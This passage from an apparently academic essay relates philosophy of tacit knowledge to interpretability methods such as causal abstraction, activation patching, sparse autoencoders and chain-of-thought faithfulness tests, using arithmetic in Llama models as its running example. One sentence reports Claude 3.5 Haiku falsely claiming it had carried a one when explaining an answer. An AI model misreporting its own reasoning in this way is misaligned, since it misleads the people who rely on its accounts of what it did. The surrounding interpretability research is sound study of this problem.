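A more serious objection is that parts of a system can fail together for reasons unrelated to any rule. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes an example of this from Davies himself. A speaker has memorised all 100 meanings separately and stores them in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells depend on two kinds of nutrient, and we can imagine that one flows along the rows and the other along the columns. If the supply to a row fails, the speaker forgets the meaning of every sentence with a certain name, just as if an axiom had been lost, even though the speaker only ever had a memorised list.

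In a language model, almost every arithmetic answer depends on an attention head that copies the first operand to the equals sign. If a researcher disabled that head, arithmetic would collapse even if the later layers contained a complete table of sums. Superposition could have a similar effect. If a network stored unrelated sums in overlapping directions, damage to one neuron would disturb many of them. The affected sums should then have little in common, so it helps to check whether the problems that fail together are the ones a rule would group together. This check is not always enough, because the rows and columns in Davies's grid also form sensible groups.

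Davies answered that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells, and that evidence from revision would reveal the difference. Restoring or cutting off a supply can't change what a name means in ten sentences at once. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether this solves the problem, since someone might invent an equally irrelevant mechanism that mimics revision. For neural networks, the counterpart of revision is activation patching. It is at least a stricter test than removal, because all the answers that depend on the patched part should change to the right new values.

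The test can also miss a rule that a system follows. A child doing column addition uses the same remembered fact for 6 + 8 in every column, so every 6 + 8 has a common cause. A chip that adds from right to left follows the same procedure, but it usually has separate gates for each column, so damage to the gates in the units column would leave 6 + 8 intact in the tens column. The patterns in Othello-GPT are like the chip's gates. They share one recipe but need separate neurons for different squares, and disabling the neurons for A1 need not affect H8. A system may therefore have hundreds of independent parts that all follow one recipe, so tests for uniformity and for shared causes can give different results.

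We can ask how Llama3-8B subtracts without deciding whether it knows how to subtract, so some of the philosophers' objections matter less here. Evans accepted that speakers do not believe the axioms of a theory of meaning, because a real belief can serve many purposes. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, warn their family or feed it to an enemy, while an axiom serves only to interpret sentences. *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) explains the resulting view, that axioms describe dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that having these dispositions is not a form of knowledge at all, which may be right.

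Wright also objected that the causal structure might show only that speakers respond to the form of words, not their meaning. This would not matter for arithmetic, because column addition is a procedure for manipulating written digits, and the person with Levesque's pamphlet can follow it without knowing that the marks stand for numbers.

The worry that one causal structure fits several descriptions is harder to dismiss. In *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, Balcarras (2023) argues that if having a grammar in mind just means being in a state with a certain causal role, then anyone who has one grammar also has many others, some of which give the same expressions different meanings. Balcarras thinks this threatens the idea, associated with Noam Chomsky, that a grammar in a speaker's mind determines what the speaker's words mean.

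Heuristics raise the same difficulty, because a map of a neuron's activity does not show whether the neuron responds to the operands or to a result computed earlier. Removal and retraining can't settle this either. If a neuron is active whenever the sum is even, the labels "the result is even" and "both operands are even or both are odd" fit exactly the same addition problems, so these tests will affect the same problems under either label. To decide between the labels, a researcher would have to change the model's representation of the result without changing the operands, and see whether the neuron responds.

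## Testing for an algorithm with causal abstraction

A researcher who tests a proposed algorithm by changing something inside a model needs to know what effect the change should have. Causal abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to respond in the same way to matching changes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. The definition applies to bags of heuristics as well as to tidy procedures, so we can use it to compare the two. However, the result depends on how we match parts of the network to parts of the algorithm, and almost every algorithm passes if we allow any matching.

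### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that determines its value from the values of other variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The solver sees two pairs of pictures and must decide whether the relation within one pair is the same as the relation within the other. The answer is yes if both pairs show the same thing twice, such as two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if both pairs show two different things. The answer is no if only one pair shows the same thing twice, such as a diamond and a square followed by two smiling faces.

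A circuit with seven variables can solve the puzzle. A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ stand for the four pictures, and each is 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The answer, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

An intervention overrides a mechanism. If we fix B₂ at 1, for example, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, but C still depends on B₂. An interchange intervention keeps one input, the base, but fixes a variable at the value it would have on another input, the source. In a neural network, this amounts to activation patching. Suppose the base shows two diamonds and two smiling faces, so B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. In the source, the first two pictures are a diamond and a square, so B₁ is 0. If we import this value into the base, C changes to 0, even though the pictures in the base have not changed.

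### When a network implements an algorithm

A network usually has far more variables than the algorithm. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons, and a rule converts the activations of that group into the variable's value. The groups can't overlap, but some neurons may belong to no group. The two models must also agree about interventions:

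τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ converts the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and converting the result with τ must give the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

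Geiger and colleagues describe a small, hand-built network that implements the circuit. Two of its neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ represent the first two pictures. If the pictures are the same, both activations are 0, and otherwise one is positive. B₁ is therefore 1 when the two activations are equal. The abstraction leaves out the four neurons in the next layer, which have no counterpart in the circuit.

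Training rarely produces such a neat arrangement. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no group of neurons that could serve as B₁ in a network trained on the puzzle. But when they rotated the space of a layer's activations, they found directions that could. A rotation is one kind of translation, a redescription of the network's state in new variables that loses no information. If an algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the translated network, it is an abstraction-under-translation of the original one. Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm exactly when this relation exists between them, relative to a suitable class of translations.

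The result depends on which translations count as "suitable". Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that works out the answer to the puzzle in one step from all four pictures. It also compares the first two pictures but does not use the result. Even so, a translation exists under which this circuit implements the original one, because the unused comparison and the final answer together determine B₂. If the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. Setting B₁ to 1 is awkward under this translation because a researcher has to fix the unused comparison at 1 and also replace the step that finds the answer with one that depends only on the last two pictures. Many people would say that this circuit does not use the original algorithm.

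### A bag of heuristics as a causal model

Geiger and colleagues use "algorithm" loosely, for anything recognisably computational that can be read as a causal model. A bag of heuristics fits this definition. Its inputs are the two operands, each heuristic is a variable whose value is how strongly its rule matches them, and the output is the number with the highest total of votes.

A diagram of this model would be wide and shallow, with arrows from the operands to every rule and from every rule to the output. Indirect heuristics would add some arrows between rules. Column subtraction would have a deeper diagram, because the tens digit depends on the borrow, and the borrow depends on the last digits of the operands.

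The two models make different predictions about an intervention on "226 - 68 =". In a bag with the three invented rules used earlier, one variable holds the range of the result (150 to 180), another its last digit (8), and another its remainder when divided by 3 (2). If we replace only the last digit with the one from 350 − 29 = 321, the result must be between 150 and 180, end in 1, and leave a remainder of 2. The numbers 151, 161 and 171 leave remainders of 1, 2 and 0, so the bag model predicts 161. Column subtraction leaves the other digits unchanged, so that model predicts 151.

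The choice of source matters because the borrow may be transferred along with the last digit. Both 226 − 68 and 350 − 29 need a borrow from the tens column, so column subtraction predicts 151 either way. The problem 359 − 28 = 331 also has a result that ends in 1, but it needs no borrow. If it were the source and the missing borrow were transferred with the digit, column subtraction would predict 161, the same as the other method, and the test could not separate the two.

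An answer of 161 would count against column subtraction, but it would not prove that the model uses all three rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. A model that subtracted in this way, with an estimate near 158, would also answer 161, because that is the closest number ending in 1. Importing a 6 would separate this method from the bag:

| Source | Imported digit | Column subtraction | Rough size and last digit | Bag with three rules |
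|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 − 28 = 325 | 5 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| 350 − 29 = 321 | 1 | 151 | 161 | 161 |
| 352 − 26 = 326 | 6 | 156 | 156 | 176 |

Answers of 161 and then 176 would be strong evidence for the rule about remainders. An answer of 151 would show that the model can change one digit independently of the others. Column subtraction requires this, but so does looking up each digit in a table, so a researcher would still need to test for the borrow. An answer of 321 would probably mean that the researcher had copied the whole result and not just its last digit.

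An unchanged answer is the hardest outcome to interpret, because the researcher may have patched the wrong activations, or the model may have other rules that still support 158. For instance, a rule for even results would count against any answer that ends in 1.

The test shows only how the model puts its answer together from the layer of the intervention onwards. If earlier layers had already calculated the result and later layers only read it out, an intervention in the later layers could also produce 161.

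### Swapping digits in Llama 3

Baeumel and colleagues carried out a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B. They had grouped neurons by digit, and they copied the activations of one group at a time from a source problem to a base problem. In their example, the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 261 + 512 = 773. Copying the units group should give 573 if the model treats the digits separately. If the model uses a bag of heuristics and a rule about division by 3 still applies, 563 should be more likely than 573, because 578 and 563 both leave a remainder of 2, while 573 leaves none.

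The intervention produced the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens digit and 68.5% for the hundreds digit. For subtraction, the figures were 49%, 19.5% and 51%. The larger Llama 3 70B gave the intended answer less often, in 7.5% to 33.5% of cases. These rates are high given how many three-digit numbers the models could have produced instead, but many cases remain unexplained.

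When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units neurons in additions, the original answer lost about 79 percentage points of probability. The intended answer gained 31 points, and other combinations of digits from the two results gained 18. The remaining 30 points must have gone to answers that contain a digit from neither result or have a different number of digits. An answer such as 563 would belong to this group, but the published figures do not break it down. The experiment is good evidence that the model handles digits partly separately, but the model may also use rules that involve several digits at once.

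The test is also fairly coarse, because on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit groups, so each swap changed a large part of the network. None of these problems involved a carry, the case in which column addition would differ from treating each digit entirely separately.

### Partial fits in GPT-2

Researchers usually run many interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. This is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm:

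IIA = (swaps after which the two agree) / (all swaps tested)

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used this measure on the small model GPT-2. They trained it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it got every sum right. They then wrote several simple algorithms, each with one intermediate variable that held one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them or the total of all three.

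The algorithms predict different results for the same swap. Suppose the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 4 + 6 + 9. If the network first adds the first two numbers, importing their sum from the source should give 10 + 3 = 13. If it first adds the last two, importing their sum from the source should give 1 + 15 = 16.

Pîslar and colleagues looked for these variables with distributed alignment search. The method rotates the model's activations, swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates between two problems, and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Training then adjusts the rotation so that the answer matches the prediction more often. They used up to 256 coordinates at a time.

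In the first four layers, the three numbers were still separate. By layer 11, the network had finished adding, and the total was the only variable the search could find. None of the partial sums fitted the layers in between perfectly. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine these numbers before it reaches the last one. The network seems to move gradually from one state to the next, at different layers for different inputs.

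The algorithm whose intermediate variable is the total had perfect accuracy at every layer, as expected. Importing the total from a source problem into any other problem should produce the source's answer, so a network that adds correctly will pass as long as the swap copies everything its answer depends on. The algorithm doesn't specify how the network reached the total, so the test has nothing to refute. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. The algorithm "subtract the second number from the first" would be just as trivially faithful to Llama3-8B.

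A description that leaves nothing out also passes automatically. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Perfect accuracy therefore means little unless we know how much the description claims and how much it simplifies.

Pîslar and colleagues dealt with the partial fits by combining algorithms. A combined model assigns some inputs to one algorithm and some to another, and leaves the rest to the trivial model. Its strength is the share of inputs not left to the trivial model. To build one, they tested each algorithm on every pair of the 1,000 possible sums, in both directions. A program then added the best-fitting inputs to each algorithm as long as accuracy stayed above a chosen threshold.

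In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required accuracy was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, the advantage disappeared. The trade-off between accuracy and coverage is clearer in a second task, where GPT-2 had to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". A network could work out the part in brackets first, or it could apply the outer "not" to each part and swap "and" with "or". The researchers wrote algorithms for the steps of both methods and tested them on layer 10. When perfect accuracy was required, single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every single and combined algorithm covered all the inputs.

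We could therefore say the same algorithm explains half of the network's behaviour or all of it, depending on how much error we accept. The gain from combining algorithms also comes partly from selection, because the program chose the inputs that fitted best and the researchers reported the fit on those same inputs. The result is a list of inputs for each algorithm, with no rule for assigning new inputs. The logic task has only 4,096 possible pairs of base and source, and the search for variables used 4,096 training examples, so it may have left few new cases for the test.

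A combined model resembles a bag of heuristics in that different variables are active for different inputs. But it uses only one algorithm for each input, while a bag of heuristics adds up the contributions of many rules.

### Any network, any algorithm

Pîslar and colleagues allowed only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the mapping between network and algorithm can be as complicated as we like. They proved that, for interchange interventions, any network that solves a task then implements any algorithm for that task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

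1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

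Most large networks probably come close to meeting these conditions. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding.

Applying the theorem to subtraction shows roughly why it holds. Because the activations identify the problem, a mapping can assign them whatever value the borrow should have in that problem. If a researcher then changes the borrow, the mapping can do the column subtraction itself, using the new borrow, and choose activations that make the network give the resulting answer. The network only has to be able to produce that answer. On prompts that Llama3-8B gets right, one mapping of this kind could make the model answer 151 in the test above, and another could make it answer 161.

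Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be found in practice. Their task was to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, and the algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complicated mapping, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a rotation, the accuracy came close to 100% only after the model had learned the task.

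The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a version of this problem. They argued that if implementing a program only requires some mapping between physical states and the program's states, almost any object implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the object must also have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if we can define the parts however we like.

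### Restricting the mapping

An obvious response is to allow only simple mappings. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear ones when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in return for accuracy. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the choice by fixing the mapping in advance instead of training it.

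The restriction to linear mappings may not matter much for arithmetic, because a circle of numbers lies in a plane and a rotation can separate that plane from the other dimensions. Geiger and colleagues point to small networks that store information non-linearly, but they knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to store a variable of an algorithm this way.

But even a linear mapping can be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. In one of their examples, the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. If the model has such a variable, replacing its value in the base with its value from the source should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but a slightly more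 flexible linear mapping seemed to succeed.

The researchers then examined the two dimensions the mapping used. One direction separated sums that need a carry from sums that do not. Moving the activations along a second direction, at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the answer by 10. The mapping had linked the two, so a difference in the first caused a movement in the second. Removing both directions from the model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed this "carry" for addition, even though changing it had the predicted effect.

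They call this a parasite feature. In another model, they used the same kind of mapping to make the gender of a sentence's subject determine whether its verb was singular or plural, which is not a rule of English. These results do not rule out a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which could store one non-linearly. The small effect of removing the two directions is also inconclusive, because models can sometimes make up for lost components. But a researcher who finds a borrow in Llama3-8B by training a mapping should also check that the model needs it to subtract.

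### Predicting unseen cases

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated mapping, because the mapping lets a researcher control the network's answers in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in cases that nobody used to construct the explanation.

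Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, whatever corresponds to B₂ does not represent sameness in general.

Complicated mappings can fail this kind of test. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that a researcher can find it from a limited number of examples or that a mapping found this way will work on new ones.

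This suggests a better way to run the test on 226 − 68. A researcher could train the mapping only on swaps for which all the methods predict the same answer, such as importing a 5, then fix the mapping and import a 1 and a 6, for which the predictions differ. A mapping trained on those last swaps might just learn to produce the answers the researcher hoped to see.

The score should also come from cases where column subtraction and the three-rule bag predict different answers. For this prompt, their predictions match only when the imported digit is 2, 5 or 8. If the test used all ten digits equally often, the bag would be 30% accurate even if the model subtracted perfectly in columns.

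Of the two replies, demanding predictions seems better for deciding which method a model uses. Even if a bag of heuristics and column subtraction both count as implemented, we can still choose between them by testing a case where their predictions differ. Restricting the mapping is also useful because it makes accidental success less likely.

Prediction can also help with neurons that do not quite match their labels. Suppose a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is also active when the result is 143. We could call this a mistake, or say that the neuron's real rule includes 143. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case and note that, strictly speaking, the network implements the algorithm with the exception built in. Calling the exception a mistake means preferring a simpler description that fits slightly less well, which is reasonable if that description predicts new cases better.

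### What a pass or a failure says about a bag

If a bag of heuristics predicted the results of swaps in disputed cases, using a mapping fixed in advance, it would meet the causal standard for an algorithm. Each rule would correspond to a component of the model, and changing that component would have the predicted effect. This would be evidence that the model has an algorithmic level, even if the list of rules were very long.

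The ablation experiments by Nikankin and colleagues were a step towards such a test, but they measured only how far accuracy fell, not which answers the model gave instead. Even with a better test, researchers would have to sample combinations of rules. Three rules give only seven ways to import one or more of them from a given source, but 3,200 neurons give far too many to try.

Both a bag of heuristics and a shorter description could pass the test. A language model might have ten separate rules, one for each possible last digit. A causal model with a single variable for the last digit is an abstraction of this bag, and the two make the same predictions whenever a swap replaces all ten rules together. A researcher could test whether the rules push towards points on a shared circle with period 10 by turning on the rule for 1 without turning off the rule for 8. If they do, the two pushes should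 combine into one that points halfway between 8 and 11 (the same point as 1), so numbers that end in 9 or 0 should gain the most. If each rule promotes only its own digit, numbers that end in 8 and numbers that end in 1 should both receive high scores. The result would need careful interpretation, because this combination of activations might never occur in normal use.

A failed test is harder to learn from. The three-rule bag might fail on Llama3-8B because the model uses a different set of rules, and a researcher could then add more rules and try again. But if the list grows after every failure, it may end up as long as a full description of the network, which passes automatically. Researchers should decide on the rules, and on how much error they will accept, before running the test.

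If column subtraction failed to describe the model's computation, that alone would not support a bag of heuristics, because the model could be using some other orderly method. Pîslar and colleagues point out that infinitely many algorithms can solve any given task, so nobody can show that a model has no algorithm by ruling them out one at a time.

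## What can be read off a model that runs on heuristics

Researchers can learn useful things about a model without identifying its algorithm, but how much they need to learn depends on their aim. A company whose model gave a customer the wrong total may only want to know what happened in that case. A company about to release a model would want to know how the model handles a whole kind of task. A safety auditor might want a list of everything the model can do.

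### One answer, one task or everything

The 2024 post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes the heuristics hypothesis, which holds that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything a network computes. The post uses "heuristic" for any simple, understandable function that a network has learned from its training data, including stored facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Heuristics in one layer can feed those in later layers, so the hypothesis allows for search and planning as long as they consist of heuristics.

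The post describes three degrees of success. In a weak victory, researchers can break down the computation behind any single answer into heuristics, discard the rest of the activations, and still reproduce the answer closely. A medium victory requires an explanation that holds for every variation of a whole task. A strong victory means knowing every heuristic in the model and how they combine.

Even the weak victory could require a lot of reading. By the post's guess, each forward pass (one run through the network, which produces one token) uses between a thousand and a million heuristics. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost three hours to read a thousand and almost four months, without sleep, to read a million. The post therefore predicts that language models will do much of the sorting.

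An explanation of one answer may also be no help in predicting the next. A list of the rules that led Llama3-8B from "226 - 68 =" to 158 may not explain its answer to "229 - 68 =", where other rules may be active. According to the post, such lists are useful despite this limit, for instance for noticing that a model has reached a familiar answer in an unfamiliar way.

Reproducing the answer is an easy test for an explanation to pass. The rule "if the prompt is 226 - 68, answer 158" passes it, and a stored fact counts as a heuristic under the post's definition. The post therefore also requires an explanation to match the model's real computation, cover all of it, contain nothing unnecessary, and make sense to people. Several explanations of the same answer may meet these conditions, and the post accepts any of them.

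The post says the theory's biggest weakness is that almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if the bag can be any size. No evidence could refute a version of the hypothesis that doesn't limit the bag's size, just as almost any algorithm fits a network if researchers can use any mapping. The claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics is easier to test. The post also acknowledges that the search itself favours simple rules.

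### Rules that share neurons

The post's estimate depends on counting heuristics, which superposition makes difficult. The studies of Llama3-8B and Othello-GPT mostly listed rules one neuron at a time. But the 3,200 neurons important for subtraction might implement many more than 3,200 rules if each neuron takes part in several, or far fewer if each rule is spread over several neurons.

Superposition can also make simple rules look irregular. Some division neurons in Llama3-8B respond to a seemingly arbitrary set of results, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. Each neuron might implement a real rule about those numbers, or it might hold pieces of several simpler rules that only become visible when we look at many neurons together.

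The usual tool for separating such pieces is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Apart from a constant, it rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. The number of directions, m, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in x, but training forces the autoencoder to use only a few of them for any one input. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature and read the texts that activate it most to work out what it represents.

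Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn largely different features, so the features that one of them finds may not be the network's one true set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions were similar enough. When autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

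In each of nine autoencoders trained on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features appeared in none of the other eight. These features were not all noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another autoencoder was active on fragments inside longer words.

The features found also depend on the size of the autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features from large autoencoders were often combinations of features from smaller ones, and that the smaller ones missed some features altogether. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one could learn nine, such as "red triangle" and "blue circle". Both would reproduce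 the activations, but a list of the model's rules would look different depending on which set of features was used to write it.

More recent results suggest that some features are stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that if a model has basic features, small autoencoders should find the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders of size 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

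These figures can be reconciled with those of Paulo and Belrose. If 70% of 4,000 features are stable, that is 2,800 features, or only about 2% of an autoencoder with 131,000. A model could have a core of common features that every autoencoder learns and a large remainder that each one divides up differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds that individual unstable features rarely reappear in another autoencoder, but as a group they span much the same subspace.

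This problem is worst for the strong victory, because a complete list of heuristics has no fixed length if its vocabulary depends on random initialization and on a size the researcher chose. It matters less for explaining a single answer, where any faithful set of units will do. Neurons may sometimes be good enough. About 1.5% of the neurons in each later layer were enough for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits can be small when counted in neurons. A small circuit is convenient to study, but its size does not show that each neuron in it does only one thing.

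### What a catalogue leaves out

Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that a complete and stable list of features would let us check safety properties, for example that a model will never lie. In 2024, an interpretability researcher argued that this hope rests on the doubtful assumption that everything a model computes consists of directions with a clear meaning. There is good evidence that models represent some things as directions, but that evidence does not establish the assumption.

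One of the researcher's examples is a feature for Arabic text. Learning that a model has this feature is informative, but listing it only as "Arabic" does not explain how the model recognises the language. The feature might respond to letters of the alphabet or to grammar, and the explanation would be far more complicated if it responded to grammar.

Some features may also make no sense in isolation. A loop that repeats an operation ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. The variable corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and we can understand it only by understanding the loop. A researcher who tried to interpret a similar feature in a network by reading the texts that activate it would probably give up.

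The strongest part of the argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and concerns tacit knowledge, his term for knowledge that a system does not store anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because, across the many continuations it searched, the first led to better positions on average. The program contains the result of this comparison but may not represent the reason for its choice anywhere. Someone who catalogued its features would find evaluations of positions but miss the search that uses them to choose a move.

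The heuristics hypothesis partly answers this objection, since the post cites the essay and proposes studying functions instead of features for similar reasons. A rule such as "if both operands are even, promote even results" describes what the network does with the information. But a list of rules can be as incomplete as a list of features if it omits how the rules interact. AlphaZero's search could appear on such a list as thousands of small comparisons. To explain the choice of move, the list would also have to record which comparisons fed into which, and a reader would still want to be told that together they formed a search.

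A longer list does not necessarily help. The researcher notes that a large enough autoencoder could assign one feature to each example in its training data. Much like the table of sums, it would reproduce every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The most practical advantage of a short algorithm is that it covers untested cases. If we knew that Llama3-8B subtracted in columns, we could predict its answer to "900 - 735 =", even though most of the experiments on its heuristics used operands no larger than 300. With a bag of heuristics, we have to know how each rule behaves on the new problem before we can predict the answer.

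The result here is 165, so a neuron labelled "the result lies between 150 and 180" should be active. But the map behind that label covers operands only up to 300. The band of operand pairs that the neuron responds to might continue as far as 900, or it might fade out. A researcher could extend the maps for a few hundred neurons and count how many behave as their labels predict. If most did, the labels would describe rules that the model has learned, but if few did, they would only summarise the prompts that the researchers used.

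Accurate labels would still not be enough to predict the answer, because it also depends on how strongly each rule responds to the new problem. A few weaker responses could determine whether the model answers 165 or 155.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether knowing part of a model's method helps to detect its failures on changed inputs. They worked mainly with the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used five tasks:

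- deciding whether an item's price lies between two limits
- completing a sentence with the right one of two names
- recalling facts
- answering multiple-choice questions
- following an instruction

For the first two, earlier research had already established a causal model. For the others, they knew only part of the mechanism.

The researchers located the variables of each causal model using only ordinary prompts and distributed alignment search, which searches for a rotation of the activations. Then they changed details that should not matter, such as replacing dollars with another currency, adding typing errors, or using names from another language. Accuracy in telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones fell in all ten changed settings, by 1 to 27 percentage points.

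Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model reached a new answer in the usual way. In the task with names, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Suppose the model completes a new prompt with the second name. The researchers copy the variable from that prompt into an old one that the model got right, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The model's answer should change from Anna to Tom. They repeat this with several old prompts. If the answer usually changes as the causal model predicts, the method rates the new answer as probably correct.

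Huang and colleagues scored each method by how reliably it rates a right answer above a wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With names from another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 and the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.767. The price task shows why the choice of variable matters. On ordinary prompts, a probe trained on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe dropped to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned signs of a correct answer that did not carry over to the new prompts.

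Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten changed settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. This is good evidence that a correct causal description is useful beyond the cases researchers studied to find it. The method also helped on tasks whose mechanisms were only partly known, so the description need not be complete.

The method requires someone to propose a causal model in advance, and it works best when that model is good. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers knew only how a language model picks an option. On ordinary questions of this kind, counterfactual simulation scored slightly lower than the language model's confidence. The method also has to run the language model on each new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer but cannot identify beforehand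 which inputs will cause trouble.

A variable can also control the answer without reliably predicting whether the answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that passed the swapping test almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly. They think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

Applying the method to a bag of heuristics would require choosing what to check. Counting the heuristics that support an answer is simplest but looks unpromising, because Nikankin and colleagues found more matching heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B on the problems the model got wrong. A quantity that many heuristics share, such as the position of the sum on a circle with period 10, seems a better candidate. If so, predicting failures would depend on finding some structure among the heuristics.

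### Reasoning in writing

A model that answers "226 - 68 =" in one step does not have to show any order in its work. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and the text often follows a familiar procedure: 6 is less than 8, so borrow; 16 − 8 is 8; 11 − 6 is 5; 1 is left in the hundreds; the answer is 158. The model can then use the written borrow when it generates later tokens.

Each of these small results still comes from a pass through the network, which may find 16 − 8 with heuristics. The written procedure is still real, because column subtraction relies on remembered facts about small numbers and is the same procedure however a person or a model remembers them.

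A model's success on a multi-step problem depends on how often it gets each step right. At 96% accuracy per step, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 66% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so about 99% of the time. A small set of digit sums is much easier to cover with reliable heuristics than every pair of numbers up to 1,000, so writing out the steps could turn an unreliable bag of heuristics into a fairly general method.

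We can learn a model's method from its written steps only if those steps produce the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it had carried a one was false, but it gave that explanation after answering. Steps written before the answer can influence it, and whether they do is a causal question. The same text could result from either of two possibilities described in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026). The computation behind a step may shape the later reasoning and, through it, the answer, or what came before the step may have already largely determined the answer.

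An obvious test is to change a step and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example from a set of school word problems. In the original step, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, which makes 8. The researchers change it so that she buys 7 more, which makes 12. The model may carry on with 12, in which case the written step drives what follows. It may point out the mistake and return to 8. Or it may continue with 8 without comment, which suggests that it was not relying on the step. The study argues that task difficulty influences the text's causal role, so a result from easy problems may not apply to hard ones.

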